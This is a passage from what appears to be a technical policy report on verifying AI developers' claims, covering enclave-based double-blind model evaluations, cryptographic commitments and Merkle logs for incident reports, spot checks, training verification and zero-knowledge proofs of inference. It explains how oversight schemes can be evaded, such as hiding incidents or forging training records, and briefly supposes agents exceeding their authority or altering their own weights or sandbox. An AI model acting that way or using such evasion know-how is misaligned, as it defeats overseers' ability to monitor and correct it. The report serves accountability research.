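Trask and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers should look for ways to avoid this half-hour of negotiation. Some of it is probably unnecessary. Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. But each side also protects itself during the approval stage, which would probably take much longer if the code handled real secrets. The team also wanted to judge the burden of getting permission inside each organisation, but gave no figure for it.

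In the rehearsal, Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner, and the researcher who wrote the test could see the model's full architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, which is public, but few developers would accept it for a new model.

### The first tests with real secrets

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that two outside organisations had separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a private Google DeepMind model, on private questions inside an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

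MLCommons' questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12,000 public practice questions and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. For the pilot, AVERI used a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The question suppliers had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the questions widely, even among the people who helped design the benchmark.

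AVERI's test ran on a server in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and a single H100. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. AVERI decrypted the model's answers for its staff to evaluate, so it received much more than the aggregate score the design normally releases.

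The partners did not publish scores, the number of questions or the length of the tests, so the public cannot learn from the pilots how safe the model is. The pilots do show that a major developer's lawyers and security staff will allow a private model into such a test, and that owners of secret questions will allow their questions in too, which is progress since 2024. Trask and colleagues again found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

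The protection was weaker than the design was meant to provide. Google's code for running Gemini uses custom functions that aren't in any public library. Replacing them all would have been too much work for the project, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or rely on the approved list to control the rest. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Google also owned the building, signed the attestation and verified it. AVERI would have had little technical protection if Google had wanted to steal the questions.

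The pilot did protect against accidental leaks. In an ordinary test, questions can end up in logs that many employees and automated systems can reach, whereas someone at Google would have had to take them out of the enclave deliberately. This was a clear improvement for a benchmark owner mainly worried about questions drifting into training data. A custodian that suspects D of cheating needs more protection, starting with a host other than D. The 2024 rehearsal had an outside host but no secrets to protect, while the 2026 pilots involved real secrets but were hosted by the model's owner.

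### Signing an audit for the public

OpenMined's procedure gives the result to whichever parties the two sides choose. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also lets the public check the result. The evaluator shows its code and questions to a regulator instead of the developer. Inside the enclave, the code runs in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the system, and produces a single aggregate result. The enclave then signs a statement that ties this result to fingerprints of the weights, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. Anyone can confirm that a model with a given fingerprint got a given score, without seeing the model or the questions.

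This also solves the problem of secret grading code differently. D doesn't need to read the code, but it has to trust that the regulator read it properly and that the sandbox will contain it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no graphics chips. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, and compressed it to four bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the tests on ordinary machines.

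| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10% but roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but that figure matches the four ordinary cores. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. If the custodian's 400 questions and their answers came to 100,000 tokens, the test would take about 15 hours in this enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics chip. The custodian would hardly notice the extra $5.68 but might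 care about the extra time.

Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times. The slowdown measured in 2026 on NVIDIA's newer chips was far smaller, so most of the overhead in the table comes from the hardware available for the prototype.

Compression is a more lasting concern. The enclave can compress a developer's model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues say this lets a developer convince others that testing the small version is a valid approximation. But the compressed model scored about 7 points lower on exam questions and wrote worse summaries. If the custodian were testing for dangerous knowledge, a weakened copy could make D's real model look safer than it is. The rates of toxic answers hardly differed, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but the test used only 500 prompts, so the gap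 is one answer.

They also suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that people can later choose which maker's signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the weights and questions easier to steal, because every enclave needs a full copy of both and an attacker only has to break one.

### Tests that are harder to seal

The five developers are counting agents' actions, but none of these trials tested an agent. Agents work by sending commands and requests to other software, but the approved list protects the questions by stopping code from sending anything out. The custodian could put imitation websites and servers inside the enclave, though D would then have much more code to review. The custodian would also need an agent's transcripts to find out why it strayed, and D might not want the enclave to release them.

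Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of advanced cyber skills safer. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or sandbox, the measurement would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. That would require continuous checking, because ordinary attestation covers only the software at launch.

Human grading was possible in AVERI's pilot only because AVERI received the answers. D might refuse to share its model's answers, since someone with enough of them can copy aspects of the model, a risk that Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge in their own design. If only a score may leave the enclave, software has to do the grading inside it. This is feasible, since MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with a group of specially tuned models, but nobody could then look at an odd grade and overrule it. The custodian could ask to see a small random sample of answers.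 D would also have reason to complain about a bad score, because it could not check whether the questions were fair.

Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold its weights. Engineers have measured protected models running on eight chips in one server, but the largest models need many servers. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details. Their 2026 report leaves such clusters to future work.

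Some evaluators also want to study what happens inside a model, for example by recording its internal signals as it answers or altering them to see how its behaviour changes. OpenMined's software could in principle run such experiments on hidden weights, but the researcher would need to know something about the architecture that the developer wants to hide. The recorded signals are also much larger than a score and could reveal more about the model. Researchers also work by trial and error, using each result to choose the next experiment. If each experiment took 27 minutes of human work, as in the 2024 rehearsal, 20 of them would take nine hours of both sides' time.

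### Leaving the test to one institution

In summer 2026, NIST began a testing programme that relies on a trusted institution instead of mutual secrecy. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a "sequestered" testbed, kept apart from the developers, where the agency tests models on data they have not seen. Participation is voluntary. In the first three tasks, models interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

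MeriTalk reports that organisations with original datasets can submit them to learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to learn how they compare with others on the same measures. NIST does the scoring and promises that nobody will use the test data to train a model. The template in NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives each model an error score with an uncertainty range. An example entry for the quantum task shows an error of 0.27, with a range of 0.24 to 0.30.

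This is much simpler than a double-blind evaluation. A dataset's owner and a developer don't have to read each other's code or negotiate each test. NIST can also compare many models on equal terms, and its staff can look into a strange result. But both sides have to trust NIST's staff and security, as they would trust the custodian that sees everything. That is probably acceptable for images of quantum devices. Holding the weights of a company's best model and questions about biological weapons would make NIST a far more attractive target for thieves, and a developer might not volunteer.

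An institution like NIST could also host the enclave for a double-blind test. The 2026 pilots had no such outside host. The institution's staff would not normally see the questions or the weights, but both sides would still have to trust them not to tamper with the machine. The developer would need to run its model with code that the evaluator could read or check against the approved list.

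## Checking that developers' reports are true and complete

Suppose developer D had 41 incidents in the quarter and reports 4. It splits the 4 into shares, the servers add everything up correctly, and the custodian publishes 26 instead of 63. No participant can tell, because the proof that D sends with its shares shows only that the reported count is between 0 and 63, which is true of 4.

Hiding the inputs also makes D less likely to be caught in this lie. A custodian that reads the reports could notice that D's count had fallen sharply since the last quarter, or ask for the transcripts behind the four incidents. With secret shares, the custodian never learns that D reported 4. If a newspaper later found 20 incidents at D, the published total of 26 would be consistent with D's claim to have reported them all. Operators who had deleted their shares to protect D from court orders could not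 prove that D had reported fewer.

### Holding a developer to its figure

The simplest remedy is a commitment, in which D publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of its figure. Anyone could discover a hashed 4 by trying every number from 0 to 63, just as they could guess a hashed email address, so D adds a long random number r and publishes

commitment = SHA-256(4, r)

Nobody can work out the 4 from the fingerprint. D can later open the commitment by disclosing 4 and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation. D can't open it as 41, because it would need another random number that produced the same fingerprint with 41, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

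The commitment also has to match what D sent to the servers. Using the earlier modulus of 101, D might split 4 into 33, 90 and 83. It publishes a separate commitment to each share, and each server checks the commitment to the share it received. The operators can then delete their shares as before. If a dispute arises, the custodian's rules can require D to open all three commitments, and the shares will add up to 4 modulo 101. D's figure is still false, but anyone who discovers the truth can now prove that D lied.

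Commitments also help with claims about models, such as "The model we now sell is the one that passed the March safety test." The tester can record the fingerprint of the weights in March, and the developer can publish the fingerprint of the weights it sells. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends this to claims about training data, code and settings, which the developer signs and attaches to the fingerprint of the released file. This stops anyone from moving a claim to a different model, but the developer can still sign a false claim. Customers who use the model over the internet would also need an enclave's attestation or a zero-knowledge proof to check which file the developer's servers have loaded.

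### Committing to a whole log

A count of 4 gives a checker little to examine, so D should also commit to the records behind it. It could publish a fingerprint of each record, but a busy developer might have millions. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an experimental internet specification built on these trees, describes one as a tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of the nodes directly below it. For a log with four records, it looks like this:

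- Bottom row: H1, H2, H3 and H4, the hashes of records 1 to 4
- Middle row: H12, the hash of H1 and H2 together, and H34, the hash of H3 and H4 together
- Top: the root, the hash of H12 and H34 together

D publishes only the root. To show that record 3 is in the log, it provides the record, H4 and H12. The checker hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12, and compares the result with the published root. If D has changed even one letter of the record, the two won't match. The checker doesn't see the other three records, and each record should include its own random number so that nobody can test guesses about its contents. Even for a log of a million records, D would need to supply only 20 hashes.

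However, if D calculates the root at the end of the quarter, it can remove 37 incidents the evening before, and the tree will still be valid but contain only the remaining four.

### Signing events as they happen

To prevent this, D has to commit to each record before it knows which ones it will want to hide. Certificate Transparency has done something similar for websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that the site belongs to the bank. A mistaken or corrupt authority can issue one to an impostor. According to Certificate Transparency itself, authorities could take a long time to deal with wrongly issued certificates.

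Authorities now enter the certificates they issue in public logs that only allow additions. The log operator returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone holding a receipt can later demand proof that the entry is in the log. The operator can also use a Merkle tree to prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, according to the IETF. Independent monitors watch the logs and alert website owners to new certificates in their names.

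An operator could also cheat by showing one version of the log to the bank and another to everyone else, but Laurie explains that people can catch this by comparing roots. An operator might instead collude with an authority, so Chrome's policy, described in Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, is that each certificate should appear in several logs. As dotat.at's *Certificate Transparency* points out, this does not help if one organisation secretly controls all the logs. Secret sharing has the same problem if the servers holding the shares collude.

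The log would have to work slightly differently for the five developers, because their records are private. D could add each agent session to its own Merkle tree when the session ends and send the new root to an outside log every hour. The log's operator would sign and date the root without seeing any records. If D deleted an incident at the end of the quarter, it could no longer produce a tree that matched the earlier roots.

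The outside signature is essential. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that does not yet send its ledger to an outside log, and acknowledges that until it does, the ledger proves "internal consistency, not independent witness." *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that an unbroken chain of hashes shows that nobody altered a training record after it was stored, but not that the record came from the process it describes.

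Linking the entries makes deletions easier to spot. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), every command that one AI agent gives another is signed and cites the messages that led to it. If someone removes a message that later ones cite, the gap is visible. Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, destroying evidence this way leaves a flagged uncertainty in the findings, never an unqualified acquittal.

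Certificate Transparency has one advantage that would be hard to reproduce for AI agents. Browsers reject certificates that lack signed timestamps, so a certificate doesn't work if the authority skips the log. FreeIPA's *Using Certificate Transparency logs* says "this is what ensures compliance." An AI agent that breaks into a computer system doesn't need a receipt from anyone. Companies whose services agents use could refuse commands that arrive without a receipt, but that would take wide agreement, and an agent that strayed might well find a service that didn't require one.

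### Spot checks

Once D has committed to its log, the custodian can test the log without reading all of it. It picks records at random, D opens them, and an inspector checks whether sessions that D labelled "within scope" really were. If a fraction f of the records are false and the inspector opens k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the records is false, each random pick misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent picks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. If 2% of the records are false, opening 150 records finds at least one false one about 95% of the time. The chance is slightly higher if the inspector never picks the same record twice. The size of the log matters only because it affects f. For D, which mislabelled 37 incidents, the results would be as follows.

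| Sessions in D's log | Share mislabelled | Chance that 150 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,850 | 2% | 95% | About 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 43% | About 810 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037% | 0.6% | About 81,000 |

Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer that falsifies its records wholesale, but they will probably miss one that hides a few dozen bad sessions among a million. The custodian can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where trouble is likely. For instance, it could draw most of its sample from sessions in which the agent got an access error or contacted an unfamiliar address, provided D has committed to those details as well.

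The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they miss half of them, the effective share falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of success with 150 checks falls from 95% to 78%. A mislabelled session is fairly easy to recognise because the transcript contradicts the label. If D rewrote a transcript before committing to it, however, the transcript will still match its fingerprint, so the inspector would need another source to compare it with.

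D should also commit to its records before anyone draws the sample. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that one company performs for another, the provider commits to its saved training states in a Merkle tree before the draw, so it cannot repair them after seeing which ones the checkers will open. The custodian and D need to agree on how to draw the sample. If D chose the random numbers, it could keep choosing until it got a harmless sample. If the custodian chose them, D might suspect it of looking for trade secrets. A public source that neither side controls, such as a lottery draw held after D commits, would avoid both problems.

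Inspectors have to see the records they open, including customers' conversations. Reading 150 sessions at D's offices or inside an enclave exposes much less than copying the whole log, but customers whose sessions are read may not be very reassured by that.

### Incidents that never reach the log

If D never logs the 37 incidents, the share of false records is zero and the inspector can open every record without finding anything wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting undeclared activity as a separate task from checking that declared activity is what the developer says it is. The paper deals with states that might hide large training runs, but the distinction applies equally to incident counts.

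Cryptography cannot close this gap, because a commitment covers only what someone commits to. The custodian can narrow the gap by finding records that D does not control.

If D rents computers, the cloud company is one source of evidence. Its bills show how much computing D's agents used, and the custodian could ask whether the sessions in D's log account for all of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses requiring cloud providers to report the computing their customers use for training, and creating an international register of AI chips. Neither proposal was designed to count incidents. Bills are also no help when D owns its data centres, and the cloud company may be a competitor.

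Physical measurements can replace the missing bills to some extent. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a power meter could not rule out. For NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the chip's full capacity for the declared type of work, so the meter alone could rule out almost nothing. When the checker could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6%.

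Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, had more success with the narrower question of whether a chip was training a model when its operator had declared only other work. A sensor on the chip's power supply flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised it in five ways. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a reference recording of permitted work, and an operator that secretly trains a model during the recording can make the monitor miss later training without any warning.

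Neither method would find D's missing incidents, since an agent that exceeds its authority uses about as much electricity as one that doesn't. These measurements can, however, show whether D left whole sessions out of its log.

People outside D may notice some incidents. When an agent submits forms to a government department or breaks into another company's systems, the department or company has its own records. The custodian could ask D to show that each incident an outsider reports was already in D's log, using a Merkle proof against a root signed before the report became public. D could not produce this proof for an incident it added after the root was signed.

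Outside reports also allow a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing. If outsiders report ten incidents involving D's agents and D's log contains only one of them, the log probably covers about a tenth of the total. If so, the true number is around 40, rather than the 4 that D reported. With so few cases the estimate could be far off, and it would probably be too low, because D has most reason to log the incidents it expects others to discover. Incidents that happened entirely inside D's systems would not appear in outside reports.

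D's employees know about some of those. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the options closest to being ready, although how well they work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Hiding 37 incidents might involve only a few people. Du and Chen acknowledge a similar limit in their system, because an auditor who has only the record cannot see anything that influences an agent outside the recorded channel.

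### Penalties

Each of these checks catches D only some of the time, so the penalty must be large enough to deter lying anyway. If inspectors have a 43% chance of finding a lie, the fine must be at least 2.3 times what the lie is worth to D, or D can expect to gain by lying. With a million sessions and a 0.6% chance, the fine would have to be about 180 times the lie's value, and a custodian would do better to improve its checks. Commitments help here too, because they prove exactly what D claimed.

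California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act do not cover most of the five developers' events, so a developer that gave a false count would break its promise to the custodian but probably not a reporting law. The custodian would therefore need a contract requiring each developer to sign its figure, allow inspections and accept a penalty for a false report.

The EU Act also requires high-risk AI systems to record events so that others can trace and audit their actions. Du and Chen describe this duty as already in force, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty could eventually give custodians better logs to inspect, at least for agents the law classes as high-risk.

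A developer might also refuse to open a record. Shavit (2023) argues in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a refusal should count as a sign of guilt, as it does in financial audits. Without such a rule, D could commit to anything it liked and, when an inspector came, claim to have lost the random numbers.

### Checking claims about training

Training is easier to check than incidents in one respect, because an inspector can repeat part of a training run to see whether it produces the same result. This isn't possible with an agent's past actions on a live website. Shavit proposed a way for governments to use repeated training to enforce rules on large training runs, such as limits on computing or bans on certain data.

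Each AI chip would run firmware that briefly freezes it at random moments and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust, and could not continue until the server confirmed receipt. Random timing matters because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in false weights beforehand.

The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the data in the order they were used, the settings and a series of saved weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and collect the hashes, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to each one. Both sides would then re-run parts of the transcript and check it against the rules on a small group of offline computers that they both trusted. The inspectors would see the result of this check but not the data or the weights.

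Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is a version of the spot-check formula. For a year-long run it comes to

inspections per year = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − share of chips in the run × share of those holding a recent hash)

where p is the chance of catching the run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and secretly goes about 10^25 operations past a legal limit. That takes 314 of its chips for a year, or 0.3% of them. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold one from the past month. To have a 90% chance of catching the company, inspectors must examine 771 chips a year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find a run this large anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

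The plan also deals with undeclared activity, using a method that has no equivalent for incidents. A large run needs hundreds or thousands of expensive chips from a few factories, so governments could keep a register of who owns each one. Inspectors would then know which chips to ask about, even if the company never mentioned the run.

Shavit acknowledges that the plan depends on several assumptions. Governments must be able to track the chips, including after resale, but companies had already bought hundreds of thousands without the necessary security features. The chip makers must sign only firmware that logs accurately. Both sides must trust the computers used for re-running. Some chips need exemptions because they do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody had a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI work. Shavit also expected that a company with unlimited physical access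 could defeat a chip's protections, but thought that most such attacks would damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. The cheap attacks on enclaves published in 2025 make this less certain, because equipment that taps the memory connections may leave the processor intact.

The hardest problem is detecting a false transcript. Chips introduce tiny random errors, so two runs with identical data and settings gradually drift apart. Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, and a dishonest developer can exploit that margin. Shavit's plan builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed that developers save weights during training so that a checker could re-run selected segments. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described ways to produce, with little computation, false records that passed the check. It concluded that nobody could build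 a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. They don't yet know when the chips will save hashes or what the weights will be, so they can't invent a false account of the training to fit the hashes. He admits that this does not obviously extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, so the data do not exist in advance. That is a serious gap for AI agents, because developers rely on reinforcement learning to train them.

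*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a test that takes less computing than re-running the training. A model is better at predicting text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. A checker can therefore take each set of saved weights and measure whether the model does unusually well on the data it supposedly saw just before. If the developer made up the weights or skipped much of the data, this effect will be missing. In tests on small language models, the team's methods caught every attack in the proof-of-learning literature and needed as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original training. The methods are not provably secure and will almost certainly miss a change to a few pieces of data. The checker also has to see the data and weights, a problem the team left to later work.

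*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging weights on chips as moderately feasible within one to five years. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or tested against determined attackers.

Researchers have built systems that apply the same idea in software. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes one that takes a small fingerprint of the weights after every training step, adds it to a signed chain, and replays a random selection of steps. Each fingerprint mixes many weights together, so a cheating developer cannot make a small, targeted change without altering it. Liu and Sharma tested models of up to about 2 billion parameters, and training at that size took at most 19% longer. The developer can then prove whether a particular text was in the training data without publishing its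 methods. But the program that signs the chain runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or alter it. That is a strong assumption, because the developer employs expert programmers and has a reason to cheat.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also discusses Shavit's alternative, in which the two sides re-run the work on neutral computers. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes how to do this for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. The provider saves the complete state at regular intervals and seals its records. To check one step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it and repeats everything from there, so saving less often makes each check longer. A custodian could use such a system to confirm that D had carried out the safety training it described. The custodian would need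 either D's data and weights or a neutral place to run the check without being able to take them away.

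## Proving a result about a model without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a neutral place to run a check. D does the computation on its own machines, keeps its weights, and sends the custodian a file showing that the result is right. Unlike with an enclave, the custodian doesn't have to trust a chip maker or the owner of a building. Cryptographers worked out the principle in the 1980s, but the proofs took too much computation to use on large neural networks until very recently. In November 2026, Anthropic published a system that can produce such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters.

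### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- *Completeness:* if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the checker accepts it.
- *Soundness:* if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting it accepted.
- *Zero knowledge:* the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether the checker could have produced everything it saw without the prover's help.

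A proof devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr does all three in one short exchange. Suppose D wants to prove that it knows a secret number x, such as the private key behind its signatures. The two sides multiply modulo 23 and add exponents modulo 11, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.

1. D's secret is x = 7. It has already published y = 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23.
2. D picks a random number, r = 5, and sends t = 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23.
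3. The custodian sends back a random challenge between 0 and 10, say c = 3.
4. D sends s = r + c × x = 26, which is 4 modulo 11.
5. The custodian checks that 2^s equals t × y^c. The left side is 2^4 = 16. The right side is 9 × 13^3 = 19,773, which is also 16 modulo 23.

The check always works for an honest D, because 2^(r + cx) is the same as 2^r × (2^x)^c.

The protocol is sound because anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same t could calculate the secret x. D's answer to a challenge of 3 is 4, and its answer to a challenge of 8 would be 6. Subtracting the first from the second gives 5x = 2 modulo 11, so x = 7. An impostor, who doesn't know x, can therefore prepare for only one challenge out of 11. Real systems use far larger numbers, which make a lucky guess practically impossible and stop anyone from finding x by trying every value.

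The custodian learns nothing about x because it could have invented the whole exchange. It could choose c = 3 and s = 4 first, then work backwards to find that t must be 9. This record is identical to the genuine one, and producing it requires no knowledge of x. The real exchange is convincing only because D had to send t before seeing the challenge.

D can also avoid the live conversation by using a hash of t and the statement as the challenge. Anyone can then check the proof later. But D can then retry in private as often as it likes, so the number of possible challenges has to be enormous.

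### From a neural network to a statement

D would prove that it knows weights matching a published fingerprint, and that running the agreed program with those weights on the custodian's 400 questions gives 24 failures. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system in enough detail for readers to follow the steps.

D first commits to the weights with a Merkle tree, then needs an exact definition of the model. Ordinary AI software rounds floating-point numbers as it computes, and its results can change with the hardware or the number of requests it processes together. Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding decision in advance.

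The next step is to turn each calculation into equations, called constraints. Suppose an artificial neuron has weights 3 and −2 and receives inputs 5 and 4. Its weighted sum z must satisfy 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 − z = 0, so z is 7. The model then divides z by 4 and rounds to the nearest whole number, c. The constraint for this step is that 7 + 2 − 4c must lie between 0 and 3, which only c = 2 satisfies.

Some steps don't fit simple equations. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, and others involve exponentials. For these, D uses a table of every permitted input and output, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and proves that each pair in its calculation appears there. *Sable* does this by converting each pair into a single number a. If the table's entries are t₁, t₂ and so on, and D used them m₁, m₂ and so on times, then for a random number Z

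sum of 1 / (Z − a) over every pair D used = sum of m / (Z − t) over the table

If a pair isn't in the table, the left side has a fraction that nothing on the right can match. Large inputs would need huge tables, so some systems split each number into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

The arithmetic is modulo a prime, about 2.1 billion in *Sable*, so a false calculation could pass if its numbers wrapped round, just as E's 98 could stand for −3. Solberg limits the numbers at every step to keep them too small to wrap round.

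D now has billions of constraints, and the custodian needs to check them without redoing the work. *Sable* uses a method called sumcheck, which reduces checking a long sum to checking one value. Suppose D has committed to four hidden numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims they add up to 10.

1. D says that the first two add up to 4 and the last two to 6. The custodian checks that 4 + 6 = 10 and picks a random number, say 5.
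2. Both sides take the straight line that has the value 4 at 0 and 6 at 1, and find its value at 5, which is 14.
3. D blends its four numbers into two in the same way. The line through 3 and 4 reaches 8, and the line through 1 and 2 reaches 6. These add up to 14, as they should.
4. The custodian picks another random number, say 3. The line through 8 and 6 has the value 2 there, and D uses its commitment to prove that its four numbers do blend to 2.

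If D had claimed a total of 11, at least one of its lines would be false. A false line crosses the true one at no more than one point, so a random choice from billions of numbers would almost certainly expose it. Each round halves the list, so a list of a billion numbers takes only 30 rounds. Weighted sums work the same way with curves instead of lines.

The blended values reveal a little about the hidden numbers. A zero-knowledge system disguises the blended values with random numbers, but *Sable* does not do this yet. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of *Sable*'s proofs would reveal a model's weights, and recommends *Sable* only for models whose weights are already public.

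### How the cost has fallen

Early systems handled small image classifiers. zkCNN, from 2021, took 88.3 seconds to prove one classification by a model with 15 million parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate the whole process for test results. Its software converts a model into constraints, runs it on a test set, and produces a proof for each answer. The developer publishes the proofs with a fingerprint of the weights, so anyone can recalculate the score. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, the whole package took up less than 100 megabytes. Publishing every answer lets outsiders look for problems that the developer didn't mention, such as worse results for some groups of people, but it also helps anyone who wants to copy the model.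 The developer could instead use another proof to add up the results and disclose only the score. The paper's largest examples were miniature language models.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) covers training as well. A developer commits to its data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later send any function of the two and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. The method reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect harmful examples planted in the data.

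Also in 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove that an output came from a language model with 13 billion parameters. The proof took under 15 minutes. The newest systems handle larger models and longer texts.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Not stated | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
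| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 18.8 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the three systems ran on different hardware.

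Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The developer spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

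The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol has all three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. The Lean check does not cover the fast software that people would run. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so an auditor would have to compare them.

Proving training is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it gets them by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results.

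### How far this is from a full safety test

Proving the answers to the custodian's 400 questions is already feasible. If each question and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens, the proving would take about an hour on one graphics chip at FlashProve's speed. The custodian would then spend about two hours checking 7.5 gigabytes of proofs. With *Sable* and 4,096 tokens for each question, the proving would take about ten hours and cost $26 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof.

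Tests of agents are out of reach because agents' sessions can be very long. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, which is less than two pages of text. *Sable* reached 16,384 tokens but ran out of memory at 32,000 on a 96-gigabyte chip.

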